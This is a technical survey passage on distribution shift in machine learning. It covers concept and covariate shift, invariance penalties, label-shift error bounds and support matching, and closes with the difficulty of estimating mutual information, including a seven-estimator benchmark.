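### When training and test inputs do not overlap

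Concept shift, I(Y;T|X), measures how the labels for the same input differ between training and test. If a new scanner, for example, makes every test image differ from every training image, this comparison is impossible. The input then determines whether a point comes from training or test, so I(Y;T|X) is zero and all of the shift counts as covariate shift, whatever labels the test images receive. The lower bound on the summed errors is also zero.

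Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which this hidden disagreement prevents any classifier on the encoder's output Z from being accurate on both training and test data. Training inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½. Test inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½. A predictor that answers 1 between −½ and 1½ is right everywhere. Suppose the encoder adds 1 to the training inputs and subtracts 1 from the test inputs. Both are then uniform between 0 and 1, so Z is marginally invariant, but each code has opposite labels in training and at test. Any classifier on Z is therefore wrong about each code in exactly one of the two distributions, so its two error rates sum to 1.

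With equal shares, the raw input has 1 bit of covariate shift and no concept shift. Removing every trace of the environment from the representation leaves the total at 1 bit but turns all of it into concept shift, which is the harmful kind.

Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the test error rate. The bound is the sum of the training error rate, a distance between the two input distributions, and a measure of concept shift. This last term is the average disagreement between the training and test labelling rules, taken over whichever input distribution gives the smaller value. For their example before encoding, they put the disagreement at ½. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show why such a number is arbitrary. The ½ depends on how one extends the training rule to inputs between 1 and 2, where there are no training data. Zhao and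 colleagues assign the label 1 to all of these inputs. Extending the rule to match the test rule there would give zero instead, and there is no way to tell from data which extension is correct.

Chen and Xia propose comparing nearby inputs instead of identical ones. They pair training inputs with test inputs to keep the average distance within pairs small, adding an entropy term to make the best pairing unique. The average distance is (up to that term) the covariate shift, and the average difference between label distributions within pairs is the concept shift. The test loss then exceeds the training loss by at most a multiple of the covariate shift plus a multiple of the concept shift. The multipliers depend on how steeply the predictor and the loss function can change. Comparing nearby inputs allows both shifts to be estimated from labelled samples of the two distributions, but it requires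 choosing a distance between inputs. The values are distances rather than bits, and the bound can be too loose to be useful for a network whose output changes steeply.

An encoder can create overlap between environments that the raw inputs lack. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, note that high-dimensional inputs often carry information that distinguishes the environments without helping to predict the label, and that removing it brings the environments closer. Their theory also assumes that some representation is both invariant and optimal for the task, but they show that even this strong assumption is not enough for adaptation to succeed in general. Whether the labels still agree after encoding depends on test labels that the learner has not seen.

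### What four criteria guarantee

Because I(Y;T|Z) involves the test data, nobody can compute it during training. Federici and colleagues compare four substitutes, each added to the training loss as a penalty with an adjustable weight. Three require knowing which environment each training example came from.

Compression penalises I(X;Z). A model must lose some training information under concept shift, but compression can discard the reliable part, as it did with shape.

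Marginal invariance penalises I(Z;E). Suppose that whether a data point enters the training set depends only on its environment and independent chance. Then T carries no information about Z beyond what E carries, so I(Z;E) = 0 implies I(Z;T) = 0, and the codes have the same distribution in training and test. The distribution of labels given those codes can still change, and in the interval example this change causes all the harm.

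Predictive stability penalises I(Y;E|Z). Under the same assumption about selection, the data processing inequality gives

I(Y;T|Z) ≤ I(Y;E|Z)

A representation that is stable across all environments has no concept shift at test, but the learner can check stability only in the training environments. If colour mismatched the label 10% of the time in each of them, colour would be stable in training and would still fail at test. A stable representation may also not exist if some labels are more frequent in some environments and the input does not account for the difference. Invariant risk minimisation seeks a stable representation, and later work adds a bottleneck to this method.

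Conditional invariance penalises I(Z;E|Y). It allows selection to depend on the label as well as the environment, as when a hospital sends mostly malignant samples. The chain rule and the data processing inequality then give

I(Y;T|Z) ≤ I(Y,Z;T) = I(Y;T) + I(Z;T|Y) ≤ I(Y;T) + I(Z;E|Y)

If label frequencies are the same in training and at test, I(Y;T) is zero and conditional invariance removes the concept shift. If they differ but the test frequencies are known, one can reweight the classifier's probabilities. A constant representation always satisfies conditional invariance, and in some problems it is the only one that does. The penalty can also remove useful features. If one hospital sees mostly one subtype of tumour and a second hospital mostly another, features that identify the subtype depend on the hospital even among malignant images, so the penalty removes them although they are good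 evidence of a tumour.

| Criterion | Penalty | Guarantee if the penalty reaches zero everywhere | Selection may depend on | Main way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | I(X;Z) | None, beyond dropping all information | – | Keeps the shortcut and drops the stable feature |
| Marginal invariance | I(Z;E) | No covariate shift on Z | E | Aligns codes that carry different labels |
| Predictive stability | I(Y;E\|Z) | No concept shift on Z | E | Training environments too alike, or no stable Z exists |
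| Conditional invariance | I(Z;E\|Y) | Concept shift on Z at most I(Y;T) | E and Y | The environment alters the dependable feature itself |

The word "everywhere" in the table's third column matters because the penalties use only training data, and a condition that holds there may fail elsewhere. We cannot choose between the last two criteria from the numbers, because the choice depends on how the data arose. Federici and colleagues altered the coloured digits in two ways, and predictive stability succeeds on one variant and conditional invariance on the other.

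### When label frequencies differ

Marginal invariance has a further cost if the label is more common in one environment than in another. Zhao and colleagues' 2019 paper derives a lower bound on the sum of the two error rates:

err_train + err_test ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

Here d_Y is the square root of the JS divergence between the training and test label distributions, and d_Z is the same quantity for the codes. The bound applies when d_Y is at least d_Z. The square root of the JS divergence is a metric, so by the triangle inequality, d_Y is at most the sum of three distances: from the training labels to the training predictions, from the training predictions to the test predictions, and from the test predictions to the test labels. The second distance is at most d_Z by the data processing inequality. When the labels are binary and determined by the input, the first and third distances are each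 at most the square root of the corresponding error rate. Substituting these limits and rearranging gives the bound.

Suppose half of the training images contain tumour but only a tenth of the test images do. The divergence between the label distributions is 0.147 bits, so by Zhao and colleagues' bound, the training and test error rates of a classifier on a marginally invariant representation Z sum to at least 7.3%. A direct count raises this minimum to 40%. Because Z is invariant, the classifier predicts tumour equally often on training and test images. Its error rate on each set is at least the gap between that frequency and the true one, so the two error rates sum to at least 50% − 10% = 40%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be loose. In the interval example, where label frequencies are equal, it is zero although the true sum is 1.

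They also trained encoders on one set of digit images so that a second network could not distinguish the codes from those of another set, in which the digits had different frequencies. In four such tasks, accuracy on the second set rose within ten iterations and then gradually fell, while training accuracy kept improving. This is consistent with the bound, though the sets also differ in many ways other than label frequency. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) later extended the bound to any number of classes.

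A related result gives the exact price of marginal invariance in bits. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, take a two-valued label and two environments, and assume that the input determines both. Let Δ be the difference in the frequency of label 1 between the environments. The largest amount of label information that a marginally invariant representation can hold is

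max I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − Δ · H(E)

In the tumour example with equal amounts of data from each hospital, Δ is 0.4 and H(E) is 1 bit, so invariance loses 0.4 bits of information about the label per image. Invariance forces the two hospitals to use each code equally often. Codes that always mean tumour can cover 10% of the images in each hospital, and codes that always mean no tumour can cover 50%. The loss comes from the remaining 40%, which must share codes that mean tumour in one hospital and no tumour in the other, so both labels are equally likely given the code.

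In the other direction, a representation that keeps all the label information must carry at least I(E;Y) bits about the environment, here 0.147, because the label itself is a clue to the hospital. Intermediate combinations are available by choosing at random between two encoders. A learned representation is certainly improvable if

I(Z;E) / I(E;Y) + H(Y|Z) / (Δ · H(E)) > 1

If a representation carries 0.1 bits of information about the hospital and leaves 0.2 bits of uncertainty about the label, the left side is 1.18, so some other representation would improve one of these quantities without worsening the other. The certificate applies to the environments in the data and does not cover performance in a new one. Using it requires estimates of the information quantities.

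Conditional invariance avoids this cost. If the input determines the label, then Z = Y is conditionally invariant however the frequencies change, and a classifier on it is perfect. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that a classifier on any conditionally invariant representation satisfies

err_train + err_test ≤ 2 · (largest training error rate in any class)

If the tumour classifier errs on at most 5% of the images in each class, its two error rates sum to at most 10%, whereas under marginal invariance they would sum to at least 40%. In the shape-and-colour example, the shape predictor errs on 25% of each class, so its error rates sum to 50%, which is exactly the limit for that example.

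Verifying conditional invariance at test requires test labels. Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore use a condition that can be checked without them. It requires the overall distribution of codes to be the same in both environments after the training classes are reweighted to match the test frequencies. They estimate the weights from the classifier's confusion matrix and the frequencies of its predictions at test. Conditional invariance implies this condition. The converse holds if codes for different classes fall into separate regions that are the same in both environments, which is again an assumption about unseen labels. In the interval example, where label frequencies are equal, the reweighted codes match perfectly even though every code has the wrong label at test.

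### Matching the support instead of the distribution

All three penalties that use the environment compare probabilities. Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, show that a weaker requirement is enough under covariate shift. They consider a learner who has unlimited data from one environment and picks any predictor on Z that is optimal there. They score an encoder by how the worst such predictor performs in another environment, averaged over pairs of environments.

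Their theorem rests on two assumptions. One predictor must be optimal in every environment, for the inputs that occur there. And the set of optimal predictions must be the same in each environment, which for classification means that every label appears in each. An encoder is then optimal if and only if it meets two conditions:

- Among the encoders that satisfy the next condition, it has the smallest achievable risk averaged over environments, so it keeps the information that matters for the task.
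- Its codes have the same *support* in every environment: any code that can occur in one can occur in all.

Such encoders exist, and a predictor trained on their codes in one environment does as well in other environments as the best predictor on the full input. This is because an optimal predictor is determined only on codes that occur in its training data. On any other code its output is arbitrary, and in the worst case wrong. The frequencies of the codes do not matter, so the representation Z = Y meets the theorem's conditions in the hospitals with 50% and 10% tumours, where the same two codes occur, even though it violates marginal invariance. The theorem does not cover the colour flip, because the optimal predictor changes there.

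Matching support across environments requires some knowledge of future environments. Ruan and colleagues prove that without such knowledge, a learned representation cannot reliably outperform a constant one. For each target outside the training support where the learned representation does better, there are many where it does strictly worse. In their experiment on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the worst-case log loss on the target style was 0.8 for encoders trained with access to that style and 4.2 for those trained without it.

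"Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift" suggests captions as a readily available way to learn which images from different environments show the same thing, because a photograph and a sketch of a dog tend to receive similar descriptions. This could explain the robustness of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match 400 million images with their captions. The paper tested CLIP on DomainBed, a collection of image datasets in which one environment is held out for testing. On a dataset of images in several styles, a linear classifier on the larger CLIP model's representation scored 93.7%, compared with 87.2% for the best earlier method. Fine-tuning with a penalty on information about the environment raised this to 94.9%. On images from wildlife cameras, CLIP with the penalty scored only 40.6%, compared with 54.4% for the best earlier method, probably because CLIP's training data contain few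 such images.

Most of the improvement came from CLIP itself, and the penalty added about 1 to 2 points on most datasets. A model pre-trained without captions did worse than the earlier methods even after the same fine-tuning. These comparisons fit the theory but do not isolate the effect of support matching, because the pre-trained models also differ in the amount and kind of data they were trained on. Ruan and colleagues chose their settings using data from the held-out environment, which their theory allows but many applications would not.

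### Few bits, large risk

The probabilities that define mutual information are those of the data on which one measures it, and this limits what a small value can promise. Suppose a sticker appears in 1 of every 1,000 training images, and a network answers "class A" whenever it sees one. Let N record whether the sticker is present. Its entropy is

H(N) = 0.001 · log₂ 1000 + 0.999 · log₂ (1/0.999) = 0.0114 bits

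Neither I(Z;N) nor I(Z;N|Y) can exceed H(N), so each is at most 0.0114 bits even if the network's answer depends completely on the sticker. The sticker changes training accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point. If it later appears on every image and there are ten equally common classes, accuracy falls to 10%. If it appears on half of the images, I(Z;N) can rise to 1 bit, about 88 times the earlier limit, although the network has not changed.

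Networks learn from such rare patterns. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022), researchers added a small pattern to a few training images of one class and found that networks learned to associate the pattern with that class. The smallest numbers of marked images tested were 1, 3 and 5, in training sets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. With 5 marked images out of 60,000, the presence of the pattern has an entropy of 0.00125 bits.

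Keeping the average number of bits below a threshold therefore does not guarantee safety against a change in how often a nuisance occurs. One remedy is to measure the dependence using data in which the nuisance is common, for example by adding the sticker to half of the images. But someone must first think of the sticker, and minimality was meant to make that unnecessary. Unlike a small value, a value of exactly zero would guarantee that Z has the same distribution with and without the sticker, so changing the sticker's frequency could not alter the distribution of codes.

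### Is invariance the wrong aim?

We have so far treated unstable information as something to remove, but removing it can also discard useful information. In the table of errors, the shape predictor has the smallest summed error, yet at test it does not use the 0.412 bits that colour could provide to someone who knew that colour had flipped. Two recent papers argue from such losses that invariance should not be the goal, or not the only one.

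In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) divide the input into stable features, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and unstable features that add information about the label in every environment. They prove that in each environment the best predictor using both has a lower log loss than the best predictor using only the stable features. The shape-and-colour example satisfies their assumptions, and adding colour lowers the uncertainty about the label from 0.811 to 0.399 bits both in training and at test. But the best predictor in training and the best predictor at test use colour in opposite directions. The result concerns predictors chosen separately for each environment, so it does not show that any single predictor gains from unstable features in a new environment.

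MaskGen trains a network to outline organs or tumours in three-dimensional scans. The network receives both the raw image and a stable representation from a frozen model, and parts of this combined input are hidden at random during training. Under certain conditions, the trained network provably cannot ignore the stable part. This is weaker than robustness, because a network can use the stable part and still make errors under shift. The predictor trained on shape and colour also uses shape, the stable feature, to set its confidence, but it is still wrong 90% of the time at test.

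The experimental case is better. On six datasets with changes of scanner type, site or disease severity, MaskGen scored 1.7 to 23.2 points higher than ordinary training on images for overlap with expert outlines (on a scale from 0 to 100). On validation data, it also beat training on the stable representation alone, by 0.5 to 5.9 points at the best masking rate. Adding the image without masking helped on three datasets and hurt on the other three. Raw images are thus worth keeping if training prevents the network from relying on them too much. It is less clear that the gain comes from unstable label information, since the frozen model may also have dropped stable fine detail.

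Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, argue that good generalisation requires learning relationships specific to each environment. They consider hidden confounders, unobserved variables that influence both the input and the label and whose distribution differs between environments. For instance, state policy may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. In one of their simulations, the outcome rises with the input within every environment, but a regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope. Adding summary statistics of each environment's inputs corrects the sign.

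The formal argument splits the information that a prediction Ŷ carries about the label:

I(Y;Ŷ) = I(Z;Y|E) − I(Z;Y|Ŷ) + ½ [I(Y;E) + I(Z;E) − I(Z;E|Y) − I(Y;E|Z)]

The split is exact and follows from the chain rule. Reddy and colleagues then claim that the bracketed expression is zero when there is a hidden confounder and either the input causes the label or the label causes the input. That would leave only the label information within environments, minus whatever the classifier fails to use, so penalties on I(Z;E) or I(Z;E|Y) would serve no purpose.

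The claim relies on inequalities that do not hold in general. If the input causes the label, the claim requires I(Z;E|Y) ≥ I(Z;E). The justification is that conditioning on a common effect opens a new path between its causes, but such conditioning can also remove existing dependence. Suppose the confounder is 0 in one environment and 1 in the other, with equal amounts of data from each. A one-bit input copies the confounder 90% of the time, and the label copies either the confounder or the input with equal probability. This example fits the assumed causal graph, but with Z = X, I(Z;E) is 0.531 bits and I(Z;E|Y) is 0.004 bits. The input carries 0.714 bits about the label, while the simplified formula gives 0.186.

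The objective also has a problem, because shape and colour together carry the most information about the label within each environment, yet the predictor trained on both is right only 10% of the time at test. Using that information requires knowing the environment.

A learner can sometimes detect the shift from unlabelled inputs. Shape and colour agree in 70% of training inputs but only 30% of test inputs. If the learner knows that shape is dependable, and that the two are independent given the label, it can infer that colour's association with the label has reversed. Inverting the colour prediction then gives 90% accuracy, compared with 75% from shape alone. The case for environment-specific prediction is therefore strongest when unlabelled test data or some proxy for the confounder is available. With a single unfamiliar input and no such information, the shape predictor remains the safer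 choice.

The evidence from real data is suggestive. On tabular benchmarks, boosted decision trees trained in the ordinary way averaged 77.0% accuracy out of distribution, compared with 64.9% for invariant risk minimisation. Giving the trees all available variables, instead of only those judged to cause the outcome, raised their accuracy from 69.9% to 77.0%. Each method's accuracy is averaged over five random settings, which penalises methods that need careful tuning. The gain from adding variables also does not show that the trees learned anything specific to an environment.

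Reddy and colleagues also estimated the shifts on eight datasets. All the estimates were above zero, which they took as a sign of hidden confounding. By the chain rule, I(X;E|Y) + I(Y;E) must equal I(X;E) + I(Y;E|X). For hospital readmission, their estimates give 0.175 for the first sum and 2.129 for the second. The two sums differ by more than 1.5 on seven of the eight datasets, so at least one estimate for each of those seven datasets is far from the true value.

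## Estimating mutual information in high dimensions

Errors as large as those in Reddy and colleagues' estimates are common when the true information is large. A real representation can have hundreds or thousands of components, and researchers have only samples of it. The true value of I(X;Z), the information a representation keeps about its input, is often infinite, which is a problem whatever the estimation method.

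### Infinite or constant information

A real number has infinitely many digits, and a network without noise can carry information about its input in all of them. In *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Amjad and Geiger (2018) prove that I(X;Z) is infinite for almost every choice of weights if the input distribution has a continuous part and the activation function is strictly increasing and well behaved. Tanh, the sigmoid and the leaky ReLU meet this condition. Narrowing the layers does not make I(X;Z) finite, since even one real number can hold unlimited information. I(X;Z) can be finite with the ordinary ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative input.

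On real datasets, which are finite, I(X;Z) is finite but uninformative. If N inputs are equally likely and no two share a representation, then I(X;Z) = log₂ N. For the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, that is 20.3 bits, whatever the layer. The value changes only when two images start or stop sharing a representation, so its gradient with respect to the weights is zero almost everywhere. Amjad and Geiger conclude that methods which trained networks with a bottleneck objective succeeded because they departed from it, for example by adding noise, building in a decision rule or replacing the mutual information with a substitute.

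The mutual information I(Z;E) between the representation and the hospital is always finite, because there are finitely many hospitals, but its exact value can be just as uninformative. Mutual information does not change under an invertible transformation. If no two images share a representation, then I(Z;E) = I(X;E), whether a network encodes the hospital directly in one unit or only in the tenth decimal place of its activations. These two networks differ in how well a simple classifier can predict the hospital from Z, which is what probes and usable information measure.

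Invariance under invertible transformations also means that the bottleneck objective can have the same value for classifiers that differ in robustness. Amjad and Geiger give an example with two input coordinates. In one class the first coordinate lies between 0 and ½ and the second is close to 0. In the other class the first is close to 0 and the second lies between ½ and 1. A classifier can separate the classes by the sum of the coordinates or by the second coordinate alone, and the objective has the same value for both. But the sums for the two classes almost meet at ½, so a little noise can push an input across the boundary. The second coordinate leaves a gap of nearly ½ between the classes.

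### Binning, noise and the dispute over compression

Two common methods give a finite value that varies between networks. *Binning* rounds each activation to one of a few levels and measures the entropy of the rounded values. The other method adds random noise to the activations, which makes inputs with nearly equal representations hard to tell apart.

A prominent dispute about deep learning depended on this choice. In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained a small network on 4,096 equally likely inputs and estimated I(X;Z) by binning. The estimates rose early in training and then fell for a long time. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this fall compression and proposed that it explains why deep networks generalise. Saxe and colleagues (2018), who also used binning, attributed the fall to saturating activation functions, such as tanh, and found no causal link between compression and generalisation.

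Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that the true I(X;Z) in this network stays at log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits throughout training, because the network has no noise and tanh is strictly increasing. When they made the bins smaller, the curves flattened towards 12 bits, so the reported changes came from the binning.

They then made compression possible by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation β to the output of every hidden unit. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) stresses that this noise is part of the network and present during training, rather than added for the measurement. Small amounts of noise do little harm. On handwritten digits, a network without noise made 50 validation errors on average, compared with 51 at β = 0.1, 86 at β = 0.2 and 2,200 at β = 0.5.

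In a noisy network, I(X;Z) is roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that remain distinguishable at the chosen noise level. Goldfeld and colleagues retrained the original small network with β = 0.005 and compared the estimates with plots of the activations. In the fifth layer, the information rose while the representations spread out, then fell from about epoch 80 as inputs of the same class formed tight clusters. The binned entropy rose and fell in the same way. The earlier experiments had therefore detected a real change in the geometry of the representations, but not a loss of information.

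Clustering was not necessary for good accuracy. With a penalty that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal, the compression disappeared and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the penalty. In the unpenalised network, the test loss rose late in training while two layers were still compressing. The comparison used one toy task, so it cannot rule out that compression helps elsewhere. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes the findings of later studies as conflicting and lists five further estimators that researchers have proposed for such networks.

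Neither remedy extends easily to larger networks. Goldfeld and colleagues sorted each unit's activations in a convolutional digit classifier into only two bins, and the entropy stayed near 13.3 bits in every layer and epoch. That is the base-2 logarithm of 10,000, the number of validation images, so almost every image still had its own binned pattern. Their estimator for noisy networks has a proven error bound, but the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the width of the layer. For the small network, whose widest hidden layer has ten units, guaranteeing an error below about 0.8 nats (1.2 bits) would have taken 4 billion samples. They used 4 million, after checking that more samples did not change the results.

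Achille and Soatto's upper bound on nuisance information, the surplus I(Z;X) − I(X;Y), is usually infinite in a noiseless network with continuous inputs. Adding noise only for the measurement does not help, because the noisy copy can carry less information about the nuisance than the representation the classifier uses. The noise must also be present when the model is used, and the surplus then depends on β.

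### How the estimators work

Most other methods estimate the mutual information between two variables A and B, such as a representation and a hospital, from sampled pairs (a, b). They fall into three families.

The oldest family uses distances between *nearest neighbours*. Its best-known member is KSG, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. For each pair it finds the distance to the k-th nearest other pair, then counts how many points lie within that distance when one looks at A alone, n_A, and at B alone, n_B. If A and B are strongly dependent, points that are close in one variable are usually close in the other, and both counts stay near k. If they are independent, many points are close in one variable but not the other, and the counts are larger. With ψ the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm, the estimate in nats is

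Î = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_A + 1) + ψ(n_B + 1)]

A related method, WKL, uses neighbour distances to estimate the entropies of A, B and the pair, then combines them. Neither method requires training, but both need each sample's neighbours to be close to it. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, roughly calculate that the number of samples must be much larger than (R/r) raised to the total number of dimensions, where R is the range of each component and r is the size of the density's features. Even with R/r = 2, 20 dimensions require far more than a million samples. Such methods often fail beyond about ten dimensions in total.

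The second family trains a *critic*, a network T(a,b) that gives high scores to true pairs and low scores to shuffled ones, in which a and b come from different samples. MINE (mutual information neural estimation) uses the inequality

I(A;B) ≥ E_true[T(a,b)] − ln E_shuffled[e^(T(a,b))]

and trains the critic to make the right-hand side as large as possible. The two sides are equal when T is the logarithm of p(a,b)/[p(a)p(b)], plus any constant. NWJ, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, replaces the second term by E_shuffled[e^(T(a,b)−1)], which avoids the logarithm of an average but gives a looser bound for an imperfect critic.

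InfoNCE turns the problem into a multiple-choice test. From a batch of K true pairs, the critic has to identify which of the K values of b belongs to each a:

I(A;B) ≥ E { (1/K) Σᵢ ln [ e^(T(aᵢ,bᵢ)) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ e^(T(aᵢ,bⱼ)) ) ] }

The third family uses diffusion models, which learn a distribution by gradually adding noise to data and training a network to reverse the process. What the network learns is the *score*, the direction in which the log density of the noisy data rises fastest. MINDE (mutual information neural diffusion estimation) compares the score of A when B is known with its score when B is unknown. If B says nothing about A, the two scores agree. Otherwise the squared difference, accumulated over all noise levels t, gives the mutual information:

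I(A;B) ≈ ∫ ½ g(t)² E‖s(a_t|b) − s(a_t)‖² dt

Here g(t) sets the rate at which noise enters. This formula is for the conditional version, MINDE-C. A joint version, MINDE-J, adds noise to both variables. Errors in the learned scores can push either estimate up or down, so neither is a bound on the mutual information.

### Formal limits

The InfoNCE estimate cannot exceed log K, however good the critic. The sum over j in the denominator includes the term for the true pair, so it is never smaller than the numerator, and the fraction is at most K. With a batch of 1,024, the estimate is at most 10 bits. Identifying one of 1.28 million images takes 20.3 bits, so measuring that much information would require a batch as large as the whole training set, and the critic would have to score more than 1.6 trillion pairs.

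Other estimators avoid this ceiling but not the underlying problem. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that a high-confidence lower bound computed from N samples, with no assumptions about the distribution, cannot exceed the order of ln N. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states a version with a short proof for the KL divergence D(P‖Q), with N samples from each distribution.

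Suppose a method reports a lower bound on D(P‖Q) above log N from N samples of Q. Consider a distribution Q′ that draws from Q with probability 1 − 1/N and from P otherwise. Every outcome is at least 1/N times as likely under Q′ as under P, so D(P‖Q′) is at most log N. Yet with probability at least ¼, all N samples from Q′ come from its Q component, so they are indistinguishable from samples of Q. A method that often reports more than log N on samples from Q would therefore exceed the true divergence on samples from Q′ more often than its stated confidence allows. The user cannot rule out that the distribution includes rare events that do not appear in the sample.

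By this standard, certifying the 50 bits in the earlier example of a large representation would take about 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵, samples. The theorem does not apply to methods that make assumptions about the distribution or provide no such guarantee.

Song and Ermon, in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (2019), showed that the variance of some critic-based estimates grows exponentially with the true information. The source of the trouble in MINE is the average over shuffled pairs. Suppose the critic is perfect, so that e^T is the ratio r = p(a,b)/[p(a)p(b)]. Over shuffled pairs, r has a mean of 1 and a mean square equal to its mean over true pairs, which by Jensen's inequality is at least 2^I, with I in bits. The variance of the average over n shuffled pairs is therefore at least

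(2^I − 1) / n

A few shuffled pairs that happen to match dominate the average. Keeping the average's standard deviation below 0.1 takes more than 100,000 shuffled pairs when I is 10 bits and about 128 million when I is 20.3 bits. Song and Ermon's remedy, SMILE, limits the critic's scores to a fixed range before averaging. This reduces the variance but adds bias, and the estimate can exceed the true mutual information.

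These limits hardly affect estimates of information about the hospital. With three hospitals, that information is at most 1.585 bits, well below InfoNCE's ceiling for any ordinary batch, and by the formula above, estimating it takes only 200 shuffled pairs. The limits do rule out a general certificate based on I(Z;X). Such a certificate would also need an upper bound on I(Z;X) to show that a surplus is small, but critics provide lower bounds. For the same reason, a low critic-based estimate of hospital information may mean that the representation is invariant or that the critic is poor.

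### A benchmark of seven estimators

Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, tested seven estimators on data with known mutual information: KSG and WKL, the critics MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE, and the two versions of MINDE. They built two families of tests.

The first family starts from the *copula*, the part of a joint distribution that describes only how the variables depend on each other. Foresti and colleagues took pairs of variables with a known dependence and transformed each variable separately and invertibly, which leaves the mutual information unchanged. The base distributions included correlated normal variables, heavy-tailed distributions, and mixtures of discrete and continuous variables. For harder cases, they trained networks to transform normally distributed data into circles, crescents and S-shaped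 ribbons.

The second family starts from real images and adds a known dependence. In one version, the two images of a pair share only a class label, so with ten equally common classes the mutual information is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, or 2.3 nats. In another, the brightness of one image depends on the brightness of the other. In both versions, calculating the true mutual information requires that the class or brightness be unambiguous from each image.

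The next table gives mean estimates in nats over ten runs with 100,000 training samples. Each dimension adds 2 nats of mutual information.

| Distribution | Dimensions | True value | KSG | WKL | MINE | NWJ | InfoNCE | MINDE-C | MINDE-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated normal | 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1.97 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| Correlated normal | 4 | 8 | 7.38 | 8.23 | 6.66 | 5.71 | 5.95 | 7.81 | 7.82 |
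| Correlated normal | 16 | 32 | 8.14 | 24.98 | 9.81 | 6.05 | 6.24 | 31.00 | 31.81 |
| Correlated normal | 64 | 128 | 4.95 | 60.73 | 9.51 | 5.84 | 6.24 | 99.58 | 103.14 |
| Correlated uniform | 64 | 128 | 4.50 | 10.06 | 9.21 | 5.87 | 6.24 | 50.08 | 30.91 |
| Log-gamma-exponential | 64 | 128 | 9.31 | 138.08 | 9.40 | 5.36 | 6.24 | 71.67 | 287.51 |

InfoNCE's estimates stop at 6.24 nats, the natural logarithm of 512, which is its upper limit for batches of 512. MINE and NWJ also level off, and KSG's estimates eventually fall as the true value rises. Only the diffusion estimators track the true value up to 32 nats on normally distributed data. WKL's average of 24.98 nats at that value is misleading because individual runs had a standard deviation of about 30.

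The fourth and fifth rows have the same mutual information, because the uniform data are the normal data after an invertible change of scale in each component, yet MINDE-C's estimate falls from 100 to 50 nats. A comparison of trained models may therefore give different estimates for two networks that carry equal information in different coordinates. MINDE's losses at 64 dimensions may partly reflect the small network used here, which had 32 hidden units per layer and about 11,000 parameters.

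With little data, the diffusion estimators were the worst. On four-dimensional normal data with 8 nats of mutual information, MINDE-C averaged 360 nats from 100 samples, 28.9 from 1,000 and 8.12 from 10,000. MINE's estimates were too low but stable, staying between 6.2 and 6.8 at all sample sizes.

The ranking also changed with the amount of mutual information. The tests used one to three dimensions and 10,000 samples. On correlated normal data with 2 nats of mutual information, the critics and nearest-neighbour methods were off by at most 0.05 nats, MINDE-C by 0.16 and MINDE-J by 1.22. At 10 nats the diffusion estimators did better, with errors of about 2 nats, against 3 to 4.6 for the others. On the log-gamma-exponential data at 10 nats, WKL had the smallest error, at 1.07 nats, and the critics were off by about 4 or more.

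Foresti and colleagues identify two causes of error that a better estimator may not remove. One is limited numerical precision. The mutual information between two normal variables with correlation ρ is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which becomes extremely steep as ρ approaches 1. At ρ = 1 − 10⁻⁶, close to the limit of single-precision arithmetic, the mutual information is only 6.56 nats, and a rounding error in ρ can change it substantially.

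The other cause is that the information may be concentrated in rare events. In one test, a single outcome occurs most of the time, but the others carry most of the information. At 3 nats of mutual information, the critics' errors rose to about 1 nat, compared with less than 0.1 nat on correlated normal data. Even a perfect critic would need many samples, because the log ratio being averaged varies so much between pairs. A rare sticker that controls a network's answer poses a similar difficulty.

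The data in the image tests most closely resemble the representations of trained models. The next table gives absolute errors in nats. A dash means that a method ran out of time or became numerically unstable.

| Test | True value | KSG | MINE | NWJ | InfoNCE | MINDE-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit pixels (784), shared label | 2.3 | – | 0.40 | 1.36 | – | 0.51 |
| Digit pixels (784), related brightness | 5 | – | 2.30 | 3.49 | – | 0.93 |
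| Photograph embeddings (16), shared label | 2.3 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Photograph embeddings (512), shared label | 2.3 | – | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – |

The embeddings came from a network trained to extract features from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The critics recovered the class information almost exactly from these embeddings but failed completely on the raw pixels of the same photographs. Foresti and colleagues recommend compressing data before estimation, even for neural estimators. But someone comparing representations would then have to choose how to compress them, and that choice may discard the information they want to compare.

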